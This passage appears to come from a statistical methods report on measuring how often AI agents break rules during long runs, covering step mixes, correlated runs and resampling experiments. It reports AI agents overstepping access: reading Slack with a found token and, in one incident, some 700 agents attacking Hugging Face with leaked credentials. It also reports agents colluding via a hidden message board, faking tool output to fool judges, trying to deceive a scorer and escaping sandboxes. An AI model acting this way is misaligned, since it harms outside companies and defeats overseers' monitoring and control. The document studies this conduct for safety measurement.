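standardised rate = Σ (fixed share of each kind of step) × (its violation rate in that part of the run)

With external actions fixed at 25% of steps, the rate is about 0.13% both early and late.

A changing mix of steps can also hide a real rise in risk. If an agent takes its external actions first and then spends most of its time checking the results, the overall rate of rule-breaking per step can stay flat or fall even as the risk of each kind of step triples.

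| | External share, early and late | Reading risk, early and late | External risk, early and late | Pooled rate, early and late | Rate with 25% external, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent rise | 10%, 40% | 0.01%, 0.01% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.06%, 0.21% | 0.13%, 0.13% |
| Hidden rise | 40%, 10% | 0.01%, 0.03% | 0.5%, 1.5% | 0.21%, 0.18% | 0.13%, 0.40% |

The choice of fixed mix matters when the risk rises for one kind of step and falls for another. If the reading risk rises from 0.01% to 0.05% while the external risk falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, the standardised rate rises with 10% external actions (from 0.06% to 0.09%) but falls with 40% (from 0.21% to 0.19%). Researchers should therefore publish the rate for each kind of step beside any standardised figure. They also need data on each kind from both parts of the run, because if no agent deletes anything in the first 50 steps, the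 early deletion rate can't be estimated.

Broad categories can hide differences too. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, applied several approval rules to recorded runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that required approval for anything classed as a write would have paused that action in 18 of the 29. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data would have paused it in all 29. A web request that is harmless at step 5 may be dangerous at step 50 because of what the agent has read in between, so risk can also rise within a single category.

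### Counting opportunities instead of steps

Another approach is to divide violations by opportunities, the steps at which the environment makes a violation possible. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Missing Boundary* how much this can matter. They gave five models legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces, such as preparing to reverse a failed software release without reversing it. Each task had a permitted way to finish.

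The researchers varied whether the agent could still see its rules or had only a summary that omitted them, and whether a tool it could use to break the rules became available. They counted a violation only if it had an effect. Each cell below covers 300 runs, half of them with added pressure to finish.

| | No unsafe tool | Unsafe tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules omitted from the summary | 0% | 55% |

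Ying and colleagues conclude that missing rules and an unsafe opportunity cause substantial harm only in combination. The comparison in the right-hand column is strong evidence that missing rules matter. The zeros in the left-hand column are much less informative, because the agent could not commit a violation without an unsafe tool.

The violation rate for agents without their rules is 27.5% when averaged across the two cells in the bottom row, but that figure depends on the researchers' decision to offer the unsafe tool in half the runs. If such agents had an unsafe tool available in 10% of early blocks of work and 40% of late ones, violations would rise from 5.5% of blocks to 22%, even though the rate in blocks where the tool was available stayed at 55%.

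The unsafe tool also appeared, by design, only after the agent had completed the permitted steps, which in the software-release task meant the third turn. The hazard per turn would therefore be zero for two turns and then jump, while the hazard per opportunity would begin at the third turn. The summary also replaced the agent's history at a fixed point, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer run from the effect of losing the rules. The published rates are per run, so they don't show a trend in either hazard.

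Opportunities can differ from one another as much as steps do. In ten other kinds of task, all with an unsafe tool and the rules omitted, 62% of runs had a violation. Agents reversed a software release without permission in all 25 runs of one task, but granted a forbidden access role in only five of 25 runs of another. If early opportunities resembled the access task and late ones the release task, the rate per opportunity would rise fivefold without any change in the agents. When the researchers restored the rules and kept everything else the same, none of the 250 runs had a violation.

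Counting opportunities is harder outside a simulation. Shen and colleagues define their hazard per opportunity, but an agent with a command line could delete something at almost any step. Researchers have to define an opportunity by what the environment allows. If they counted only the steps at which an agent considered a forbidden action, an agent that rarely considered one but always went through with it would have a rate of 100%.

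### The dispute over adjustment

Researchers who hold the step type fixed want to isolate the agent's disposition, meaning how likely it is to break a rule in a given kind of situation. If a billing job requires most of its database changes at the end, violations may rise late because of those changes rather than a shift in the agent's disposition.

One objection to adjusting for the mix of steps is that agents partly choose their own steps. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulated case in which a user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent searched a running service's settings, found a secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking for authorisation. If a researcher made "steps with access to a secret token" a separate category and held its share fixed, the adjusted estimate would leave out the risk that the agent created by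 finding the token.

Events during a run can also influence which steps an agent takes. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) tested agents with several kinds of faulty tool response. One kind changed the agent's most likely next action 15 times, nine times to an action that writes data. Another kind changed it 28 times, 16 times to a tool that re-reads the current state. The counts are small, but they suggest that setbacks can push an agent towards riskier steps or away from them.

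The agent is only partly responsible for the result, as with Bouke's split between attempts and effects, because the task also shapes the mix of steps. Sometimes a researcher can estimate how much each contributes. In the apparent-rise example, suppose that the permitted way to do the late part of the task requires 20% of steps to be external actions, but 40% of the agent's steps are. At 20%, the late rate would be about 0.11%. The task would then explain about a third of the rise from 0.06% to 0.21%, and the agent's choice of steps would explain the rest. This split is only approximate because it depends on a reference solution, and many tasks have several acceptable ones.

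| Estimate | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate over all steps | How likely is a violation at this stage of a run? | Rises from 0.06% to 0.21% |
| Rate with a fixed mix | Does the same kind of step become riskier? | Stays at 0.13% |
| External share compared with what the task requires | Does the agent take more risky steps than it needs to? | 40% instead of 20% |

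An operator deciding how long to let an agent work on similar jobs needs the first estimate. A developer who wants to know whether the agent's behaviour has changed needs the other two. Even if the rate stays level when the mix of steps is held fixed, the agent may still be escalating by choosing dangerous steps more often, and its hazard includes that risk.

Researchers can also hold the situation fixed instead of the step type. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 54,218 conversation histories from its internal coding work and let each model choose its own actions in the next turn. This method compares models rather than early and late steps, but it still includes the risk that each model created by its choices in that turn.

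### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls by deployed agents appeared irreversible, which is the best published figure. If such calls were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one, but they probably cluster in certain jobs.

The estimate has other limits. Claude classified the calls, and it could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so long workflows count for more than short ones. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easier to undo than a payment or an email.

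Irreversible tools are much more common than irreversible calls. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes and put 21.5% in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts and cover the tools available to agents, so they don't show how often agents use each tool. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance, only about half of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class.

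The mix of steps is also changing across the industry. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that tools for taking actions grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although the study tracked downloads, which don't show whether agents called the tools. If each step using an action tool carried a 0.5% risk of a violation and every other step 0.01%, that shift alone would raise the pooled violation rate from 0.14% to 0.33%. A researcher who compared short runs from 2024 with long runs from 2026 could mistake this increase for an effect of run length.

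Reading can be irreversible too, because a company can replace a leaked password but can't undo the leak. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Overwriting accounted for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. Like other incident reports, these can't be used to calculate a rate.

### Weighing violations by cost

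Irreversibility differs from severity because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, an action that someone can later compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime. The expected harm of a step is the probability of a violation multiplied by the harm the violation would cause. The table applies this formula to 1,000 hypothetical steps.

| Kind of step | Steps | Chance of a violation | Cost of a violation | Expected violations | Expected cost |
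|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 900 | 0.01% | $1,000 | 0.09 | $90 |
| Sending a message | 95 | 0.5% | $2,000 | 0.475 | $950 |
| Deleting data | 5 | 0.1% | $500,000 | 0.005 | $2,500 |

Deletions account for less than 1% of the expected violations but about 71% of the expected cost. A change in the deletion risk would barely affect the overall violation rate, but it would matter more to the operator than anything else in the table.

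Weighting violations by cost addresses this but makes the estimate depend on very few events. In 100,000 steps with this mix, there is a 61% chance of no deletion violation. The measured total would then average about $104,000, all from other violations, well below the true expected total of $354,000. A single deletion violation would bring the total to about $604,000. If it fell in the second half of a run, harm would appear more than ten times higher in late steps than in early ones.

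Many studies count only violations above some level of severity, which can create a false trend in the hazard. Suppose the hazard is constant, but each early violation costs $9,000 and each late one $11,000, perhaps because the agent has more finished work to destroy. With a threshold of $10,000, the measured hazard would be zero early and positive late. A high threshold can also hide a real rise if only minor violations become more common.

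The choice of threshold can change how large the difference between two models appears. In OpenAI's matched comparison, a monitor rated each model's behaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-6 Astra had 30% fewer tasks rated 1 or 2 than GPT-5.6 Sol (13.62% of tasks against 19.46%), and 53% fewer rated 3 or above (0.063% against 0.135%). Neither model had any tasks rated 4, so a study that counted only that level would have found no difference.

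A defence can also reduce the number of violations while the worst ones become more common. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, tested GPT-4o mini against malicious instructions hidden in its data. A defence that marks untrusted text cut the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three, which could easily be chance. Runs at the next level down fell from about 30 to 24 of the 50 in each condition (60% to 48%). Without counting lower levels, total harm would have risen if each of the most severe cases did more than three times as much harm as a case at the next level.

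Severity also affects which runs count as still at risk. If an agent slightly overstates its progress at step 10 and deletes a database at step 200, a hazard estimate based on the first violation of any severity drops the run at step 10 and misses the deletion. To measure the risk of severe violations, researchers should keep each run in the count until its first severe violation, even if it has minor ones earlier.

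## Runs that are not independent

Most of the bounds and sample sizes given so far assume that the outcome of one run gives no information about another's. Agents' runs can break this assumption in three ways. Researchers often run the same model on the same task several times, and a task that leads to a violation once will probably do so again. Runs may share an environment, so one misconfigured server or leaked password can affect all of them. Agents may also communicate, and one agent's violation may lead others to join in. In each case, the runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

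### What a repeated run is worth

Suppose each run has the same chance p of containing a violation, and any two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, the runs are independent. If ρ is 1, all runs of a task end the same way. The number of violating runs among m runs of one task then has this variance:

variance = m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

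The first term sums the variances of the individual runs, and the second adds the covariance between every pair. If the runs are independent, only the first term remains, so the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ measures how much the correlation inflates the variance. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and use it because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated runs of language models.

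For 100 tasks run ten times each with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 1,000/5.5 ≈ 182 independent runs. Repeating each task more times would barely help, because runs of a single task never carry more information than 1/ρ independent runs, which is two in this example. The table shows other ways to divide 1,000 runs when ρ = 0.5. The last column applies the rule of three, or the exact formula behind it, to the equivalent number of independent runs.

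| Tasks | Runs per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Rough upper bound per run after zero violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 50.5 | 20 | 14% |

These bounds are approximate because the design effect is exact for the variance of an average but not for the chance of seeing no violations, which depends on how the risk varies between tasks. With 100 tasks and ten runs each, the bound is about 1.5% if a few tasks lead to a violation half the time and the rest never do. It is about 1.0% if the risk follows a beta distribution, a common choice for rates that vary between groups.

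### Measured correlations

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71. Running 100 questions ten times each would be equivalent to about 270 independent runs at the lowest GAIA correlation and about 125 at the highest.

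The lowest figure came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.629.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using a fixed number of runs to cover more questions rather than to repeat each one more often. However, their formula for the margin of error divides by the total number of runs, as if the runs were independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between runs on the same question, the margin of error would have to be almost six times as wide for the result to apply to new questions.

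In 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, all the runs had the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, expected roughly 60% if the runs were independent. The gap could come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, faults that affected several runs at once, or both.

Bay and Yearick separated differences between tasks from dependence between runs. They used records of a small Llama model that answered 500 maths problems in five sessions, with 256 attempts at each problem per session. The correlation between attempts at the same problem was about 0.40, but nearly all of it came from differences in difficulty. After allowing for those differences, the correlation was about 0.0007.

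The number of runs to count therefore depends on which tasks the estimate is meant to cover. If the agent will only ever be given the same 100 tasks, 1,000 separate runs are close to 1,000 pieces of evidence. For predicting the risk on new tasks, 182 is more appropriate. The near-zero correlation also comes from a model answering maths problems, without tools or a shared environment that could link its attempts.

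All of these correlations are for task success, and the correlation for rule violations could be very different. Suppose 1% of runs contain a violation. If half the tasks carry a 2% risk and the other half none, ρ is only about 0.01, and running each task ten times increases the variance by 9%. If 2% of tasks carry a 50% risk and the rest none, ρ is about 0.5. The overall violation rate is the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure the correlation from the violations themselves.

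### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest example of contact between agents is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to capture a secret code. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

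OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But the agents all installed software through the same service, Artifactory, which did not keep its users' activity separate. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs had already used Artifactory in May to leave each other notes. In June, agents in an earlier evaluation gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline after an outage in early July, replaced it with a fresh copy and resumed testing on 7 July.

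The main account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible discovered that it could post messages by creating Artifactory folders with the text in their names. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

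About 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July. They soon worked out how to calculate the secret codes, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any code they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this scorer, which OpenAI had not set up, and the mistaken belief spread through the board.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. The share of agents on the board attacking Hugging Face then rose from about 20% to over 90%. In total, about 700 agents took part. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack was outside their tasks but thought it would help the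 group.

All three sources of correlation were present. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the same research model, which OpenAI had trained during the period when earlier agents were leaving notes. The agents shared a package service, and many had impossible tasks. They also gave each other instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

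Contact between agents affected the transcripts as well as the violations. Agents shared a technique for faking the output of their tools, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain faked output. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more successful version could have made a judge miss violations in many runs at once. Some agents also persuaded others with little budget left to try risky experiments. A few of these experiments crashed the run, so how one run ended could depend on a message from another.

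METR's counts are approximate. AI agents did much of the reading, and METR warns that they made errors. Its data cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and most of the times in the data are reconstructed.

### One event or 700

Whether to count the attack as one event or 700 depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

| Question | Count | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
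| How many runs took part in the attack? | About 700 | Does not measure how often attacks start |
| How often do agents join an attack once it is under way? | Over 90% of 533 agents already on the board | All 533 could read the same messages |
| How often does a batch of agents like this one break into a company? | One batch out of one | The chance could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100% |

The first count describes the scale of the incident. If there were 20,000 agents, for example, about 3.5% of them took part. Treating the 20,000 as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 3.2% to 3.8%, but another batch could easily produce no attack, or a much larger one.

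The last row is closer to what a developer needs to know before launching another batch, but a single batch provides almost no information about it. The lower limit of 2.5% is also too high, since people are studying this batch only because it contained an attack.

For some behaviour, the right count is between one and 700. Many of the 1,200 agents were already looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, so those earlier attempts are closer to separate events. OpenAI reports that two agents independently broke out of their sandboxes into the underlying virtual machine on 9 July. Agents also built message boards in May, June and July. These could count as three events, but they are not fully independent, because the model that dominated the July attack had trained while an earlier board was in use.

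Runs can be linked even if the agents never communicate. For example, the four Claude Opus 4.7 runs that Anthropic found attacking the same company shared one configuration error.

Even a slight correlation matters in very large batches. If 20,000 runs have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 201, and the runs give an estimate only about as precise as 100 independent runs would.

### The chance of at least one violation

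A developer launching many agents may care most about whether any of them breaks a rule. If each of N independent runs has a chance F of containing a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. The formula has the same form for steps with a constant hazard.

With F = 0.1% and N = 1,000, the chance that at least one run breaks the rule is 63% if the runs are independent. Bouke notes that if they are not independent, the chance can be anywhere between F and the smaller of 1 and NF, which is 0.1% to 100% in this example. It is 0.1% if all 1,000 runs always end the same way, and 100% if exactly one of them always breaks the rule, perhaps because the first agent to take a password prevents the others from using it.

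When runs share a cause of violations, such as a fault, the chance of at least one violation is usually lower than the formula for independent runs gives, but the violations come in larger groups. Suppose 1% of batches have a configuration fault that gives each run a 10% chance of a violation, and the other 99% carry no risk. The average risk is 0.1% per run. In a batch of 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one violation is only about 1%, but a batch with the fault contains about 100 violations.

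Results with no violations are therefore much less reassuring. There is a 37% chance that 100 of these batches, or 100,000 runs, contain no violations. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.003%, although the true rate is 33 times that.

Contact between agents can also change F itself. Suppose an agent working alone has a 0.01% chance of starting an attack. With 10,000 agents, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If 700 agents take part whenever an attack starts, the average chance of a violation per run is about 4.4%. That is 440 times the figure for an agent working alone, so tests of isolated agents would miss almost all of this risk.

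Bouke proposes testing the effect of contact by comparing agents that can share information with agents that cannot, while keeping the total number of attempts the same. More violations among the agents that share would suggest that contact adds to the risk, beyond the effect of running many agents.

### How clusters create false trends

Correlation between runs mainly makes the uncertainty in an estimated trend look too small, so a few similar runs can be mistaken for a general rise in risk. Correlation does not by itself push the estimated trend up or down.

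Suppose researchers run 100 tasks ten times each and record the first violation in each run. They find that 10 fall in the first half of their runs and 24 in the second half. If violations were independent and the hazard were constant, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But suppose the 10 early violations came from ten different tasks, while 14 of the late ones came from just two tasks, in which agents reached a locked file near the end, and the other 10 came from ten more tasks. Early violations then occurred in 10 tasks and late ones in 12, which is no evidence of a general rise in the hazard.

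A cluster can also hide a real rise. If the two tasks had presented the locked file near the start, the count would have been 24 early and 10 late. The total could then have fallen even if the hazard had doubled on most other tasks.

### Calendar time and step number

A false trend is especially likely when many runs start together, because an event then affects all of them at about the same step. Suppose agents take 100 steps a day and a large batch starts on Monday. On Thursday, one agent posts a stolen password where all the others can read it. The hazard jumps from 0.05% to 0.5% per step at about step 301, and the length of the run looks like the cause.

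Starting another batch on Wednesday separates the two explanations.

| | Batch started on Monday | Batch started on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken on Thursday | 301 to 400 | 101 to 200 |
| Rise if the password is the cause | From step 301, on Thursday | From step 101, on Thursday |
| Rise if run length is the cause | From step 301, on Thursday | From step 301, on Saturday |

With staggered starts, researchers can estimate both effects in one model:

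log[h / (1 − h)] = α(step) + γ(day)

Here α describes how the hazard changes with the step number, and γ describes how it changes with the date. If every run starts on the same day and works at the same speed, the step number determines the date, and no amount of data can separate α from γ.

The same confusion can hide a real rise in attempted violations. If an operator tightens permissions on Thursday, the hazard may stay level at step 301 even though the agents have become more likely to attempt a violation.

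Even with staggered starts, the Wednesday batch may differ from the Monday batch, perhaps because its agents find a message board that earlier agents built. Researchers could allow for this by adding a separate effect for the starting date. But the current date and the starting date together determine the step number, so researchers could not then separate the steady trends in these three variables. They could still detect a sudden jump on one date.

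Many of the OpenAI agents began on 7 or 8 July, and OpenAI launched more on 10 and 11 July. Participation in the attack rose sharply on 11 July among agents already on the board, and agents that found the board during the attack joined very quickly. This suggests that the date mattered more than how long each agent had been working. METR's charts show times instead of step numbers, so run length may still have had a smaller effect.

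Runs can also end together. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including many from two batches with different starting times. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but does not know why. All 11 main coordinators that METR identified had stopped by then, and activity on the board fell sharply. In a data set with only one batch, this could have looked like agents stopping on their own after a certain number of steps.

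### Resampling whole clusters

Researchers can allow for these correlations by resampling clusters instead of individual runs. With 100 tasks, they draw 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs of each task they draw. They then recalculate the trend and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval that reflects how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

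The cluster should include every run affected by whatever makes the runs similar. Nguyen and Fithian had 228 tasks but based their intervals on 79 families of related tasks, because an agent that succeeds at one task in a family tends to succeed at the others. If agents share a server or a message board, the cluster is every run that used it. In the Hugging Face attack, that would include runs from separate evaluations, since OpenAI found that the agents reused one another's techniques and credentials.

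This method fails when there are very few clusters. With one batch, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. With five batches, one of which contained an attack, about a third of the resamples contain no attack. The interval for the share of batches with an attack runs from 0% to 60%, even though the true chance cannot be zero, because an attack occurred. An exact calculation gives 0.5% to 72%.

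If none of the five batches contained an attack, the exact upper bound on the chance of an attack in the next batch would be 45%, whether each batch contained 100 agents or 10,000. Reducing that bound to 5% would take 59 batches without an attack.

A developer can get more clusters from the same number of runs by splitting the runs into many small batches, each with its own package service and credentials. Sixty isolated batches of 100 agents provide much better evidence about batches of 100 than one batch of 6,000 does. But they can't show what would happen if 6,000 agents found a way to communicate.

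## Experiments that measure risk at a chosen point

Even with many isolated batches, researchers may wait a long time for an agent to reach a dangerous situation. They can instead save a run at a chosen step and have the agent continue from there many times. This method, called resampling, lets them test a rare situation as often as the experiment requires.

### Resampling from a saved history

Suppose an agent finds the production password in one run in 1,000 and, when it does, uses it to change the database 5% of the time. Researchers would need about 20,000 runs for each violation if they started every run from the beginning, but about 20 if they started just after the agent found the password.

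The researchers save everything that could affect the agent's next action, including the conversation so far, the files and any running programs. They restore a separate copy for each continuation and let the agent continue with its usual settings, including some randomness in the model's choice of words. Then they count how many continuations have a violation at the next step. If 12 out of 200 do, the estimated hazard is 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. If the continuations last several steps, the researchers stop counting each one as at risk after its first violation.

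This gives the hazard for one history. To estimate the average hazard at step 100, researchers have to resample from many clean histories that reach that step.

### Anthropic's resampling results

Anthropic used resampling in its September 2026 assessment of the break-ins it had found in its own records. A language model judged whether each continuation repeated the harmful action. When a continuation lasted more than one turn, a Claude model simulated the tools' responses.

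The internal research model had stopped its attack after it recognised a real company. When Anthropic resampled from that point, the model backed down in only 5.5% of continuations of up to 10 actions each. The original stop was therefore probably luck, which nobody could have learned from the single transcript.

The 5.5% figure does not show how long the attacks would have lasted. If each run had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every block of 10 actions, half the runs would stop within about 120 actions. But if a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, many runs might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

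Researchers can also edit a saved history to test what causes a behaviour. For example, Anthropic changed the details of the company, or added a statement to the model's reasoning and had the model continue from there.

| Change to the history | Continuations in which the model backed down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fake | 0% |
| Neutral statement added | 14% |
| Statement that the environment is simulated | 0% |
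| Statement that the environment is real | 100% |

The neutral statement is a useful control because adding any text may change what the model does. The other two statements are therefore better compared with 14% than with 5.5%.

Another experiment measured how quickly a reminder wears off. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. When the message was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. This rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the message, 45% after two and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This is direct evidence that a rule can lose influence within a few steps of an agent's own work. However, the saved points were close to harmful actions in Mythos 5's original run, and Anthropic warns that resampled models may partly be continuing harm already in their history. The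 experiment is therefore weak evidence about the hazard of a first violation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied continued violations more directly in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It gave Claude models the beginnings of sabotage attempts by another model, cut off at various points. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. None of the four sabotaged research unprompted. The test doesn't establish that a model's own violation raises its risk of another, because a different model had begun the sabotage. UK AISI also cautions that models may not encounter such histories in the real world.

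### Replaying the whole task

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran models through them from the beginning, so that no model inherited another's actions. In one scenario, the agent had to capture a secret code that it could reach only by going outside its permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious software package or breaking into another company's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

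The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is far too large to be chance, but Anthropic has several doubts about the rates themselves. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often agents in real use face an impossible task with unclear permissions. The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have held back in a real one.

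These are rates per run, so they also don't show when the risk was highest.

### Comparing steps 20, 100 and 400

To test whether risk rises during a run, researchers can save the same run at several points. Suppose they choose 100 long tasks and, for each task, one run that reaches step 400 without a violation. They save each run at steps 20, 100 and 400. At each point they add the same tool response, which reports that a database table is locked and that the agent can either ask for permission or unlock it with a password. Unlocking it breaks a rule. They then draw 20 one-step continuations from each saved history, or 6,000 in total.

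| Step at which the run was saved | Continuations | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 120 | 6.0% |

Every row includes the same runs, so a changing mix of low-risk and high-risk runs cannot produce this rise. A changing mix of steps cannot produce it either, because the agent faces the same decision each time. Each task also keeps its full length throughout, which matters because Zhao found that models made more errors on the same early steps when the task was longer.

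The uncertainty in the rise depends on how the 80 extra violations at step 400 are spread across tasks. If 40 tasks each have two more violations at step 400 than at step 20, and the other 60 are unchanged, resampling whole tasks gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 5 percentage points. If five tasks each have 16 more and the other 95 are unchanged, the interval is about 0.8 to 8 points. Treating all the continuations as independent would give roughly 2.8 to 5.2 points in both cases.

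Drawing 40 continuations per history instead of 20 would barely narrow the interval in the second case, but doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by about 30%.

Because the researchers add the locked table themselves, they measure how the agent responds to a particular temptation, not how often it encounters one. To estimate the ordinary hazard, they would also have to sample continuations from the unedited histories, where violations may be much rarer. The results also cover only runs that go 400 steps without a violation, and these may be safer than average.

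### Choosing which histories to save

Histories taken from incidents overstate the risk. Suppose 1,000 clean runs reach step 100. Ten of them are in a situation with a 50% chance of a violation at the next step, and the other 990 have a 0.1% chance. The hazard at that step is about 0.6%. But if researchers wait for violations and resample only from the histories that led to them, they will get an average of about 42%, roughly 70 times the actual hazard.

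Random sampling solves this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI applies it to chat. The researchers took random points in real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Across 60 predictions, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. These rates pool replies from every stage of a conversation. To estimate the hazard at step 100 of agents' runs, researchers would have to sample only from runs that had reached step 100 without a violation.

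Random histories may also make a test harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It classified resampled conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

A random sample can still miss rare situations, so researchers can sample more of the histories that look risky. They then give each of these histories less weight in the average, which requires knowing the chance of selecting each history.

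Drawing many continuations from each history would not make up for having only a few histories. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the histories of three incidents, each ending just before another model took a harmful action. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every continuation of one history, about half the continuations of another and almost none of the third. Testing only one of these histories would have given a badly misleading picture of the model.

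### Restoring the environment

Resampling also requires an environment that researchers can copy. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that some coding agents' software resets only the files, which loses any running programs. It therefore treats files and the memory of running programs as one state, which a system can save once and restore for many continuations. But restoring an agent's own machine cannot take back an email or undo changes to another company's database. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) identifies such outside effects as a limit on current methods for saving and restoring agents.

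The alternative is to simulate the outside services. In OpenAI's tests on its employees' coding work, a language model simulated the tools. When the simulator had little information, another model comparing simulated and real runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator was also given the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to live services.

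An imperfect copy of the real environment can still cause large errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The actual figure was 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

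If late steps depend on more outside services than early ones, the copy may become less accurate as a run goes on, creating a false trend or hiding a real one. Researchers can check for this by resampling the original model at each saved step and comparing its behaviour with that in the real runs. A mismatch at step 400 but not at step 20 would suggest that the copy had become less accurate by the later step.

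### Searching for rare violations

Sampling random continuations is inefficient if the hazard is tiny even in a dangerous situation. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for unsafe continuations with a system called BOA. BOA builds a tree of possible continuations, a few words at a time. A judge scores the branches, and the search goes deeper into those that look unsafe. When a branch uses a tool, the search continues from the result the environment returns.

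BOA ignores continuations that are too unlikely. The researchers choose a fraction ε, and a continuation counts only if the model is at least ε times as likely to produce it as a typical continuation of the same length. Among those that count:

safety score = total probability of safe continuations / total probability of all continuations

A score of 1 means every continuation above the cut-off is safe. In tests of four open models on 72 prompts, BOA found unsafe continuations that the usual method missed. The usual method always takes the model's most likely next word and judges the single result. On prompts where that method had rated all four models safe, Llama 3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88. The search took between two and six minutes per prompt on average, depending on the model.

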